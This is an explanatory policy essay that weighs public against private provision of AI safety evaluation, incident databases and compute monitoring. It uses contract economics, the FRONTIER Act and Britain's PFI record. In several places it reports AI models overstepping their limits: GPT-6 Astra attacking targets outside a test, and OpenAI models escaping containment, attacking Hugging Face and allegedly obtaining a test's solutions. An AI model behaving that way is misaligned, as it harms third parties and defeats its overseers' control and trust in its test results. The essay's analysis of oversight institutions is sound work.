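# Should AI safety evaluation and monitoring infrastructure be publicly or privately provided?

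## What would be provided, and by whom?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of developers build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Evaluating and monitoring these models requires permanent staff and equipment. Evaluation labs test the models, incident databases record what has gone wrong, and compute monitoring tracks the computing power that developers need. Governments run some of this infrastructure today, and private firms, non-profits and the developers themselves run the rest. Several bills before the US Congress in 2026 would settle part of this division by law. Older industries have faced the same choice between public and private provision. From the 1990s until 2018, for example, Britain signed long contracts under which private companies financed and ran public buildings, and its auditors have written extensively about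 the results.

### The three kinds of infrastructure

An evaluation lab is an organisation with the staff, computers and access needed to test what AI models can do and how they behave. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and described the method in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Testers gave the model a cybersecurity exercise in a full simulation, switched off the filters that normally block attacks, and watched whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. The model attacked such targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A test like this requires access to an unreleased model, which in practice means the developer must cooperate, either voluntarily or because a law compels it.

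An incident database is an organised record of harms, failures and near misses involving AI systems. Reporting may be voluntary or required by law. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count as an incident any event that caused or could have caused harm to individuals, property or the environment. One example is from July 2026. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The AI Incident Database's *hugging face* page lists the event as incident 1604 and includes the allegation that the models obtained the test's solutions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has a separate entry in its own monitor, *OpenAI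 AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

Compute monitoring means tracking who holds and uses large amounts of AI computing power, through chips, cloud accounts or data centres. The closest thing to an example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill proposed in the US House in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill covers any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred million billion billion steps of arithmetic. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts such a training run. Larger frontier developers, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would keep a public registry. This monitoring is limited because it only lists companies and relies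 on them to come forward. A developer that started a huge run without disclosing it would be missing from the registry until someone compared the registry with records of chips or cloud accounts.

### Why markets may supply too little

Developers already test their models, partly for their own protection. The economic case for doing more starts with harm to other people, which economists call an externality. Hugging Face had no say in how tightly OpenAI sealed its test. According to Booth, the company reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The damage was limited, but the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more harm.

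Developers can underspend on safety when most of the potential harm would fall on others. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm, 90% of which would fall on outsiders. Society gains from the test, but the developer would spend $1 million to save itself $500,000, so it skips the test if it considers only its own costs. Lawsuits can narrow this gap by making the developer pay for some of the harm to outsiders, but only after the harm has happened and only up to what the company can pay.

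Safety findings are also close to what economists call a public good, because one reader's use of them leaves just as much for the next, and once they are released it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that aviation became safe by archiving and studying its accidents, and that without a shared record of AI failures every product team starts from zero. But a company that writes up its own failure lets its rivals learn from it for free, and may also give evidence to lawyers suing it. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build a federation of such records, but after eight years it has not materialised as hoped.

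The argument is weaker for evaluation than for incident records, because a firm can sell a test report to one client and withhold it from everyone else. Such a market exists. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 63% success rate for the model on Irregular's easy hacking challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular published those results, but when a firm sells a report that stays with the client, the public learns nothing from it.

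The developers also hold most of the information. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, argues that publishing more would not be enough, because many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It also finds that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. Expertise and computing power are scarce outside the companies too. A 2024 report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem*, records Anthropic's comment that the people who know how to attack a model to find its weaknesses worked inside private AI labs. A 2026 commentary in Fortune still placed most frontier safety expertise there, and Tech Policy Press made a similar point about the data and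 computing power that auditors need.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. UK AISI found more unsanctioned attacks by Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be right, because the tests differed and UK AISI had turned the filters off. But anyone who read only OpenAI's overview would have had a more favourable view of the model's safety.

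Externalities and public goods are reasons for somebody to pay for more testing than developers would choose, and the information problem is a reason to compel access. A government could do both and leave the testing to private organizations, so none of this is a case for state-run laboratories. Governments may also provide too little evaluation and monitoring. McGregor thinks it is politically hard to collect data that could increase the liabilities of powerful companies, and suggests that governments start with security incidents, where they meet less resistance.

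### "Public or private" is several choices

Someone has to set the standards for oversight infrastructure, pay for it, own it and operate it. Someone also has to be able to compel access, decide what to publish, and enforce the result. These jobs are usually split among different parties.

The Loss of Control Observatory and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor each depend on several kinds of provider, so neither can usefully be classed as public or private. The Observatory counts cases in which AI systems escape their users' control, including more than 300 in July 2026. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that UK AISI, a public body, funds it, that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a non-profit, manages it, and that its data come from users' posts on X, a private company's website. An expert group of an intergovernmental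 body develops the OECD's monitor with support from a charitable foundation. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news-tracking platform, Event Registry, supplies the articles.

Neither can require anyone to report anything. The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would add that power. Developers would have to report any "critical safety incident", including loss of control of a frontier model, to the government.

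The same bill divides evaluation more finely between government and private firms. Government would license private bodies, which the bill calls independent verification organisations (IVOs), to judge whether the very largest developers control their risks adequately. Each of these developers would hire an IVO, which would have a legal right to see unredacted material at any time, a stronger power of access than many public inspectors have. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who alone could suspend the model.

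A public evaluator can have just as little power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework in which CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. The requirement would therefore work only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

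Where no law applies, the company keeps control over any part of an assessment that it does not choose to hand over. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models and safeguards from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols on scope, a secure on-site environment and the timing of publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that, two months before the pilot, the company had published four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gave it time to fix problems before findings came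 out. Delaying publication to allow repairs is ordinary practice in computer security, but giving the company a say over which questions assessors ask is a larger concession, and it would remain an issue even if the assessors took no money from the company.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop a test: government does it, government does it with contractors, third parties do it with grants, or the AI company does it. It also distinguishes developing a test from conducting it, though the line can blur. With private bodies hired by developers included, six forms cover most of what exists or what legislators have proposed.

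| Form | Who owns and operates it | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | The state | Taxpayers | UK AISI, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Contractor-operated public laboratory | The state owns it, a contractor runs it | Taxpayers | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy |
| Grant-funded non-profit | The non-profit | Governments or foundations | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for the Loss of Control Observatory |
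| Licensed private verifier | A private body with a government licence | The developer | IVOs under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
| Company-paid evaluator | A private body that the developer chooses | The developer | Annual compliance auditors under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
| Self-assessment | The developer | The developer | OpenAI, in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra |

The table includes Lawrence Livermore because of its legal form, which frontier AI testing could also take. Biometric Update describes a bill that would place a compulsory testing programme inside the Department of Energy, most of whose national laboratories are run by contractors.

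The two FRONTIER Act rows are more alike than they look, because the developer hires both the verifier and the auditor. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that the verifier assesses whether a developer's safety framework is good enough, while the auditor checks whether the developer follows it. Licensing lets government decide who may do this work and remove those who misbehave, but the developer is still their client.

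### How a PFI deal works

A public-private partnership (PPP) is a long-term contract under which a private party builds or runs something for a public purpose and bears part of the risk. The Private Finance Initiative (PFI) was the British PPP programme, and its reformed version was called PF2.

For a hospital, for example, the health authority first writes down the results it wants, such as wards available for use and floors clean to a given standard. The private side decides how to achieve them, according to guidance from NISTA, the British government's infrastructure authority. The winning bidder sets up a special purpose vehicle, a company whose only business is this contract. The vehicle borrows money and raises more from shareholders to cover the upfront cost, then hires one subcontractor to build the hospital and others to look after it.

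The authority pays the vehicle a regular "unitary charge" over the life of the contract, usually 25 to 30 years, rather than paying for the building when it goes up. *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020), by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, breaks the charge down into debt repayment, financing costs, maintenance and any other services. If wards are out of use, the authority can pay less. The vehicle reviews its own performance and reports back, as the model's designers intended.

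When the contract term ends, the hospital normally passes to the authority, a step called handback. The two sides then have to agree on the hospital's condition and who owes what for repairs. The *White Fraiser Report*, which the government commissioned in 2022 to look into disputes across the sector, also considered an industry proposal for a special council on expiry and handback. The proposal suggests that people in the industry expected some contracts to end in dispute.

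In ordinary outsourcing, a hospital that owns its building hires a cleaning firm for a few years and can change firms when the contract ends. In full privatisation, the state sells the asset permanently and customers pay the new owner. PFI falls between the two. The public authority remains the customer and eventually gets the building, but it is tied for a generation to one supplier and that supplier's lenders. NISTA identifies private borrowing as the main difference between PFI and other partnerships.

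PFI is useful evidence because it was extensive and well documented. The National Audit Office's *PFI and PF2* (2018) found over 700 deals in operation, with a capital value of around £60 billion. It also noted that more than 90% of government capital investment was publicly financed, so PFI projects can be compared with many ordinary public ones. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned private finance for infrastructure* (2025) could draw on more than 140 of the office's publications. The earliest contracts have now ended, so people can judge them over their whole life. AI evaluation bodies are only a few years old and have no comparable record.

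The main limit of the comparison is that governments mostly used PFI to buy buildings, whereas in AI oversight they would be buying judgement. A special purpose vehicle could build a secure data centre for UK AISI, and the institute could cut the charge for every day the machines were down. It is much harder to write a clause that cuts the charge when testers fail to think of the right attack. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure, and a buyer who cannot tell a good test from a bad one cannot reduce payment for the bad one. PFI is therefore a fair guide to providing the data centre and to the effects of a 25-year government commitment. For the testing itself, privatised laboratories and company-paid auditors are closer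 precedents, because they also sold judgement.

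## When does theory say a service should not be contracted out?

Economists call a contract incomplete when it cannot specify in advance everything that will matter, so that someone must decide later. Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on such contracts. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), parties who cannot agree in advance on what to do in every eventuality must at least settle who has the right to decide. That right normally belongs to the owner. Ownership would make no difference if a government could write a complete contract, because it would get the same service from a company as from its own staff.

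*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) applied this idea to prisons, whose contracts are long but still leave a great deal open. A government could copy the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult prisons into a contract, but these typically required a prison to have a written policy without specifying what the policy should be. A company running an immigration detention centre in New Jersey hired former warehouse guards, which its contract allowed, and skimped on training, in breach of the contract. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

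### How the model works

In the model, one manager runs a facility, either as a government employee or as a private contractor who owns it. The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and the contract is too vague to forbid this. The manager can also put effort *i* into improving quality, which adds β(i), net of the improvement's cost. Effort is measured in money, so each unit of either kind costs 1. The manager and the government can both observe all of this, but neither could prove it in court.

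Society does best when the total gain, c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i, is as large as possible. Each kind of effort should continue until one more unit returns exactly what it costs. Writing c′ for the extra saving from one more unit of effort, and likewise for b′ and β′, the best outcome requires:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

A private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone. It keeps the whole saving, and the government suffers the loss of quality. Improving quality is different, because the agreed price doesn't cover it and the contractor has to negotiate for more money. The model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally, so the contractor stops where:

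c′(e) = 1 and β′(i)/2 = 1

The contractor does not bear the damage b, so it cuts costs too far. It also improves quality too little, because it receives only half of the benefit.

A public employee needs the government's permission for either kind of change, so the two bargain over the saving minus the damage. The employee's position is weaker than the contractor's, because the government can take part of the idea and hire someone else to carry it out. The model uses λ, a number between 0 and 1, for the share of the gain that disappears if this employee leaves. The employee gets half of that share:

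(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

An irreplaceable employee (λ = 1) has as much reason to improve quality as a contractor, and an employee who is easier to replace has less. Public employees therefore cut costs and improve quality too little, but they have no reason to make a cut that does more harm than good.

Hart and colleagues prove that costs are always lower under a private contractor. Quality can be higher or lower, because the contractor puts more effort into both improving the service and cutting costs in ways that lower quality.

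### A worked example

Suppose that effort e on cost cutting saves c = 4√e but does a lot of damage, b = 3√e, that effort i on quality produces a gain of β = 4√i, and that λ = 0.5. The contractor sets c′ = 2/√e equal to 1, which gives e = 4. This saves 8 but does 6 in damage and takes 4 in effort, so society loses 2. On quality, the contractor chooses i = 1, which produces a gain of 4 for 1 in effort and brings the total to 1.0. The public employee hardly cuts costs and improves quality only modestly, but the total is higher, at about 1.86.

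Now suppose the damage is only b = √e. The contractor does exactly what it did before, because it ignores damage. The same cuts save 8 and take 4 of effort, but they now do 2 of damage, so society gains 2 where it previously lost 2. The total rises to 5.0 under the contractor but only to about 2.73 under the employee, who still makes too few of the cuts that are now worthwhile.

| Damage from cost cutting | Arrangement | Cost-cutting effort (e) | Quality effort (i) | Net gain |
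|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, b = 3√e | Best possible | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| | Private contractor | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| | Public employee | 0.016 | 0.25 | 1.86 |
| Low, b = √e | Best possible | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 |
| | Private contractor | 4 | 1 | 5.0 |
| | Public employee | 0.14 | 0.25 | 2.73 |

(The 1997 paper assumes that damage does not slow down as cuts deepen, and a square root breaks that assumption. The solutions hold anyway, because the net saving c − b still has diminishing returns.)

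With these numbers, the two arrangements do equally well when the damage is about five-eighths of the saving. Even in the high-damage case, the contractor does better if λ is below about 0.25, so a government that gives its staff almost no reward for good ideas can do worse than a contractor who harms the service.

Stockholm's ambulances provide an unusually clean test of the theory because dispatchers send private and public ambulances without regard to who owns them. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, compared patients who had called from the same residential block. The contracts tracked response times but not deaths. Private crews reached patients 7% faster, but their patients had a 1.4% higher risk of dying within three years, or about 420 additional deaths for each year of service. Private crews also left 32% more patients at home.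 Knutsson and Tyrefors attribute the difference to staffing, because the private firms relied more on overtime and temporary workers and gave less training on the job. By their estimate, the value of the lost life considerably exceeded the money saved.

### Building and running under one contract

PFI contracts combined construction with decades of operation. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, asks when that combination helps, assuming that private firms do the work either way. The builder can do two things that the contract doesn't cover: make the building more pleasant to use and cheaper to run, and take shortcuts that lower both running costs and quality. Hart's example of a shortcut is a prison builder who installs an electric fence so that the operator can hire fewer guards, even though the government may not have wanted one.

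If the government hires one firm to build and another to operate, the builder gains nothing from investing in a better building or in shortcuts that reduce running costs, so it puts up the cheapest building the contract permits. If one firm does both, it pays the running costs, so it invests in the better building and in the shortcuts until another pound spent on either saves only a pound in operation. It still spends too little on the building because it ignores the benefit to users.

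Bundling is therefore better when the service is easier to specify than the building. The government can then rule out most shortcuts by writing good service standards, and it gets sensible design features that it could not have listed itself. When the building is easy to specify and the service is not, the shortcuts do more harm and separate contracts are better. Hart tentatively suggests separate contracts for prisons and schools, and thinks a partnership might suit hospitals. He also thinks policymakers focus too much on private finance, since it is hard to imagine a better borrower than a government that can tax.

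A data centre for UK AISI could meet Hart's criterion if the contract covered only the building and its upkeep. Adding testing to the contract would be a mistake, because a firm that provided both could save money by installing fewer chips and using them to run shorter tests.

### What this implies for testing AI

An evaluation lab can easily cut the depth of its testing. AISI has a simulated network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack successfully. No model it tested could finish the exercise until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. A lab that stopped at 10 million would have reported a failure, and a buyer who saw only the result could not have known that the lab had stopped too early. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate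 what AI agents* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and that the newest models scored even higher with more than 100 million.

A buyer should write a minimum token budget into the contract, but that minimum would soon be out of date, because AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* finds that recent models in particular need large budgets to show what they can do. A good test also requires more than a large token budget. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each had to work with. More queries and a larger auditor helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, while access to the model's internal workings was decisive in catching a developer who substituted a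 false response for the model's real one. A contract that set the same requirements for every audit would therefore be wrong for some of them.

Buyers often lack basic facts about how a test was done. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what AI vendors tell public-sector buyers, describes one vendor that reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test data. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats AI capabilities as a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after using it. People therefore rely on test scores, but they are no better placed to judge the tests.

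Outsiders can sometimes see that an investigation was shallow. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers had seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from the report. Nobody outside the company can tell what a longer investigation would have found, so it is hard to value the difference.

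The harm from a shallow test could be large. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites safety problems that UK AISI and CAISI found before release and developers then fixed, and a cheaper test might have missed some of them. Hart and colleagues assume that cost cutting never does more damage than it saves, but acknowledge that it can. In AI testing it probably does, because a shallow test saves a few days of work and computing, and the damage could be a dangerous model on the market. With b = 5√e in the example above, the contractor would leave society worse off by 3, while the public employee would make no cuts and still deliver a benefit of 1.75.

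Evaluation also needs constant invention, which the model predicts contractors will do better, and this weakens the case for government laboratories. A laboratory with weak incentives to improve its tests might run them thoroughly, but they would soon be obsolete. AISI found that two AI models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in one of its cybersecurity test sets, so the set could no longer measure their limits. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had a similar problem. Most of the tasks behind its original measure of AI progress took people eight hours or less, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) recognises that METR must build new ones as capabilities advance.

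The 1997 paper recommends private provision for weapons, where innovation is extremely important and the government can specify how a weapon must perform. It leans towards public provision for prisons, where the government can't specify quality and there is little room for innovation. AI evaluation needs as much innovation as weapons and is about as hard to specify as prisons. It most resembles health care, where Hart and colleagues see huge gains from innovation and huge damage from cost cutting, and give no firm answer. Nobody has measured these gains or this damage for AI evaluation, so the model can't settle whether to contract it out.

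A government can separate inventing tests from deciding whether a model has passed. Contracting out is less risky for inventing tests, because the government can try a new test on models whose weaknesses it already knows and reject the test if it misses them. A verdict on an unreleased model is much harder to check without repeating the work.

Contracting out is also riskier when the government's requirements change often. "The Proper Scope of Government" (1997) argues against privatising foreign policy because the government would keep changing its mind and have to pay the contractor each time. Testing priorities also shift with each new AI model, and a contractor that the government cannot easily replace could charge heavily for every revision.

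### Objections to the model

The most natural reply is that reputation and competition discourage firms from cutting quality. Hart and colleagues accept much of this. If customers can judge quality and choose freely among competing suppliers, private provision achieves the best possible outcome, because a supplier that cuts corners has to accept a lower price. Elderly care in Sweden may be an example. *Privatization and quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) studied the effect of opening it to private providers, and Knutsson and Tyrefors cite it as finding lower mortality in private nursing homes. They suggest that choice could explain the contrast with ambulances, since people having a heart attack don't compare providers.

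Competition will work less well for evaluation as long as customers can't recognise a shallow test. Missing a danger damages an evaluator's reputation only if the danger later materialises and someone traces it back to the test. Having several evaluators test the same AI model would help, because a careless one would stand out, but someone has to pay for the duplication. The economic model also assumes that the buyer wants quality, but a developer that hires its own evaluator may be content with a shallow test.

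Others blame the people who write the contracts. IFN's *Procure Better* describes a project, led by Tyrefors, that examines whether stricter requirements and more expertise in Stockholm's ambulance tenders can overcome the problems the theory predicts. If they can, the 420 deaths are evidence against the contracts used at the time, not against contracting out in general. Buyers of AI evaluations could improve their contracts in the same way, although frontier AI changes much faster than an ambulance service.

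Non-profit providers are a possible compromise. A non-profit's managers cannot pay themselves its surplus, so they have less to gain from skimping. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) among the sources for the view that this makes a promise of quality more believable. In the high-damage case above, if non-profit managers value any money they bring in at half what a for-profit owner would, they cut costs less but also innovate less. The total is 1.75, which is higher than the contractor's 1.0 but slightly lower than the public employee's 1.86. If commitment to the mission keeps their quality effort at the contractor's level, the total rises to 3.0. The argument for non-profits depends on that commitment. *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* reaches a compatible result by a different argument, finding that under incomplete contracts the party that values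 the benefits most should own the service, whoever makes the key investment.

The value of λ is also open to dispute. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls for public evaluation institutes with special programmes to recruit and pay elite evaluators, and suggests that the market may underpay them. Such evaluators are hard to replace, so λ should be high, and a public lab should innovate almost as much as a private one if its pay rules let staff share in the value of what they contribute. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* argues instead that government incentives are weak because public managers lack control over decisions and the state is more willing to cover their overspending. If so, a public lab would need real authority over its work and a firm budget as well as scarce experts.

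Finally, the basic model assumes a government that wants what is best for society. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption and find that a government may privatise too much or too little, depending on how it falls short. A corrupt politician privatises too much, because a company will pay a large bribe for a valuable contract, while a would-be public manager would pay nothing, since the government could replace them before the work began. A politician who rewards supporters with public jobs privatises too little. A lazy government manages contracts badly. At the New Jersey detention centre, for example, immigration officials did not enforce even the terms they had. Public ownership brings a different risk for AI evaluation, because a government that controls a laboratory can cancel a test whose result would embarrass it.

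## Did private finance cost the public less?

Governments can borrow more cheaply than companies, so privately financed projects had to save money elsewhere to make up for their higher interest. In its 2018 review, the National Audit Office found that PFI projects cost more in cash than publicly financed alternatives, and that data on their benefits were still lacking.

### What the headline figures compare

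Public bodies still had £199 billion of charges to pay on projects with a capital value of about £60 billion. The charges were more than three times the capital value partly because they included forecast inflation into the 2040s and covered upkeep and services, which a publicly financed building needs too. The £199 billion was a forecast of every payment from 2017-18 onwards. Only about half of the annual charges, which came to £10.3 billion in 2016-17, went on repaying debt and paying returns to lenders and shareholders.

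The school comparison is closer to like for like. The Department for Education had estimated what it would pay over the whole contract for one group of PF2 schools, and what the same schools would cost with public money. The National Audit Office modelled the public option as a government loan at 2.5%, added up the cash payments for each option, and found that PF2 cost about 40% more. BBC News' *PFI deals 'costing taxpayers billions'* wrongly reported that the schools cost 40% more "to build"; the department's work so far had found that the type of finance made little or no difference to construction costs.

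The 40% is also a forecast for a single group of schools, and outsiders cannot fully check it. In its reply to a freedom of information request, *Underlying data used in NAO 2018 report 'PFI and PF2'* (2024), the National Audit Office released the raw figures but withheld the assumptions behind them because the department had supplied those in confidence. The request had asked what each option covered, which readers need to know to judge whether the comparison was fair. In a similar calculation in 2011, the House of Commons Treasury Committee estimated the cost of a privately financed hospital at 70% above that of its public equivalent.

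In Hart's model, bundling construction with operation can make a building cheaper to run. The National Audit Office found no evidence of this in its hospital samples, where services cost about the same with or without PFI, though some of the data were more than ten years old. In newer figures from London, PFI hospitals paid more for services such as cleaning, but the health department thought differences in risk and cleaning standards might explain the gap.

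### How the interest adds up

A borrower who repays a loan in equal yearly sums pays

A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

each year, where P is the amount borrowed, r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. For £100 million over 30 years, A is £5.10 million at 3% and £7.26 million at 6%. The total comes to £153 million at 3% and £218 million at 6%, so doubling the rate more than doubles the interest, from £53 million to £118 million.

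The actual gap between private and public financing costs was often about this large. The government's 2010 infrastructure plan put PFI's cost of capital at 2 to 3.75 percentage points above the rate on government bonds. Four social housing deals from 2013, when credit was scarce, had projected returns more than 5 points above that rate. *Private Finance Projects* (Humpherson, Finlay and colleagues, 2009) reports that before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders charged only about 1 point more than the government paid to borrow. But shareholders, who supplied about a tenth of the money, expected returns of 10% to 15% a year.

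Comparing total cash payments overstates the difference, because a pound due in 30 years is worth less than a pound today. If the government can borrow at 3%, the payments on the 6% loan are worth £142 million in today's money, £42 million more than the sum borrowed. On the same basis, a premium of 2 to 3.75 points costs between £28 million and £54 million for every £100 million of construction. To offset that, avoided overruns, lower running costs and better upkeep would together have to be worth at least as much.

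They would also have to cover the costs of the special purpose vehicle. Managing and administering it cost 1% to 2% of the total payment, and lenders typically charged an arrangement fee of about 1% of the loan. The vehicle also had to buy private insurance, which the government usually does not buy, and hold spare cash to satisfy its lenders. The National Audit Office estimated that these vehicles held more than £4 billion in cash in total.

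### What the extra money bought

PFI's defenders reply that government borrowing looks cheaper than it is. Lenders charge a government little because taxpayers will repay them even if the project goes badly, so taxpayers carry a risk whose cost is not included in the interest rate. Under PFI, investors carry the risk and charge for it. Humpherson and colleagues thought this reasoning was sound in theory, but doubted that the two kinds of finance cost the same in practice once risk was counted. That would require strong competition among lenders and bidders, which had not always existed.

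PFI did move some risk to the private sector. Few projects failed, and when one did, contractors and lenders normally lost the most. PFI also gave builders a strong reason to finish, since payment started only when the building was ready for use.

The evidence on punctuality is weaker than both sides have suggested. Beckett, Drazin and colleagues (2009), in *Performance of PFI Construction*, surveyed the managers of English public building projects that cost over £20 million and finished between 2003 and 2008. Among PFI projects, 69% opened within a month of the contracted date and 65% kept to the contracted price, compared with 63% and 54% of other projects. The difference in punctuality could be chance, because the PFI figure alone could be anywhere from 60% to 78% within its margin of error. The managers also reported on their own projects, and the surveys covered different mixes of buildings.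 Beckett and colleagues warned against comparing the two groups directly.

An older comparison was much more favourable to PFI. The National Audit Office's *PFI construction performance* reported that 24% of PFI projects were delivered late, compared with 70% of public building projects in a 1999 survey. By 2009 the office considered the earlier data too old to compare with its new results. The National Physical Laboratory at Teddington, a specialised scientific facility, was the only PFI building in the earlier census that was still unfinished.

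A building delivered at its contracted price can still be expensive, because bidders can raise their price before signing to cover unexpected costs. The Treasury Committee found that some did. The buyer then pays for those costs whether or not they occur.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. The European Court of Auditors' Special Report 09/2018 examined 12 partnerships with EU funding in France, Greece, Ireland and Spain. Seven of the nine completed projects were two to 52 months late, and five motorways in Greece and Spain needed almost €1.5 billion more in public money. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025) cites broader OECD research finding that partnerships usually deliver on time and on budget. The OECD found no evidence that they deliver better infrastructure in its advanced economies.

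Even where PFI prevented overruns, there were cheaper ways to prevent them. A fixed-price contract can limit overruns on a publicly financed building. A government could also use private finance only during construction, which Britain never tried under PFI. Most of the risk ends once a building opens, and the National Audit Office knew of no operating PFI deal in which lenders had lost money. Yet taxpayers kept paying for private finance for about another 25 years. In France, the public sector often guarantees a partnership's debt after construction, which can make the finance much cheaper.

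Investors who sold once the risk had fallen could earn high returns. Two of the original shareholders in the contract to widen the M25 motorway sold their half of the project in 2016-17, and the National Audit Office estimated their return at about 31% a year over eight years. The sale did not increase what the public paid. The high return may mean that the original deal overpriced the risk, but the office had not examined this.

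Maintenance is the best argument for PFI. The contracts required buildings to meet a set standard, and PFI hospitals spent more on upkeep than other hospitals. Public owners could and did delay repairs when money was short. Health trusts reported that their backlog of critical repairs grew by more than half between 2014-15 and 2015-16, to £2.3 billion. Meanwhile, the Treasury let the NHS move over £1 billion from its capital budget to day-to-day spending across two years. Governments could also protect maintenance by ring-fencing the money or signing long maintenance contracts, but they rarely do.

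Someone still had to enforce the protection. In Stoke-on-Trent, PFI schools were in such poor condition that officials had to secure a £30 million improvement fund from the private partner, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Government's use of private finance for infrastructure* (2025). Nobody has established whether PFI buildings last longer than public ones, so nobody can say how much of the extra cost was justified by the higher spending on upkeep.

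### Why the official comparison was disputed

Before signing a PFI deal, a public body had to compare it with a "public sector comparator", an estimate of what the same project would cost with public money. From 2004 to 2012, public bodies made this comparison with a standard Treasury spreadsheet, which converted all future payments to their value in today's money.

The spreadsheet favoured PFI in two ways. It spread the PFI charge over the life of the contract but put the public option's construction costs in the first few years, as if the government could not borrow. It also discounted future payments at 6.09% a year, when the government's average cost of borrowing in 2012-13 was 2.09%.

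At a discount rate of 6.09%, the thirty yearly payments of £7.26 million on the £100 million loan are worth about £99 million today. Under the spreadsheet's method, private borrowing at 6% would therefore appear slightly cheaper than paying £100 million of public money at once, although the repayments would total £218 million in cash.

The National Audit Office's *Review of the VFM assessment process for PFI* (2013) tested the spreadsheet on six projects approved in 2010. In the original versions, PFI was more expensive than the public option for two projects. When the office used the government's borrowing rate, or spread the public option's payments as a government loan would, PFI was more expensive for five.

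The Treasury rejected this reworking. It argued that a hospital trust cannot issue government bonds and has only the budget that ministers have already set, so it has to decide whether to spend that budget on a new hospital or on something else. The National Audit Office recognised the logic but was concerned that many people took the spreadsheet to show whether PFI was cheaper than government borrowing. The Treasury's approach makes sense for a single trust, but much less sense for the government as a whole, which decides how much to borrow and whose taxpayers ultimately pay the charges.

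The second dispute was about risk. Public projects tend to overrun, so the spreadsheet added an "optimism bias" adjustment to the public option for the period after the contract date. It added none to PFI, whose price was fixed by then. Such an adjustment is reasonable, but the Treasury had told departments in 2004 to collect the data needed to set it, and they had not. Project teams relied on their own estimates instead.

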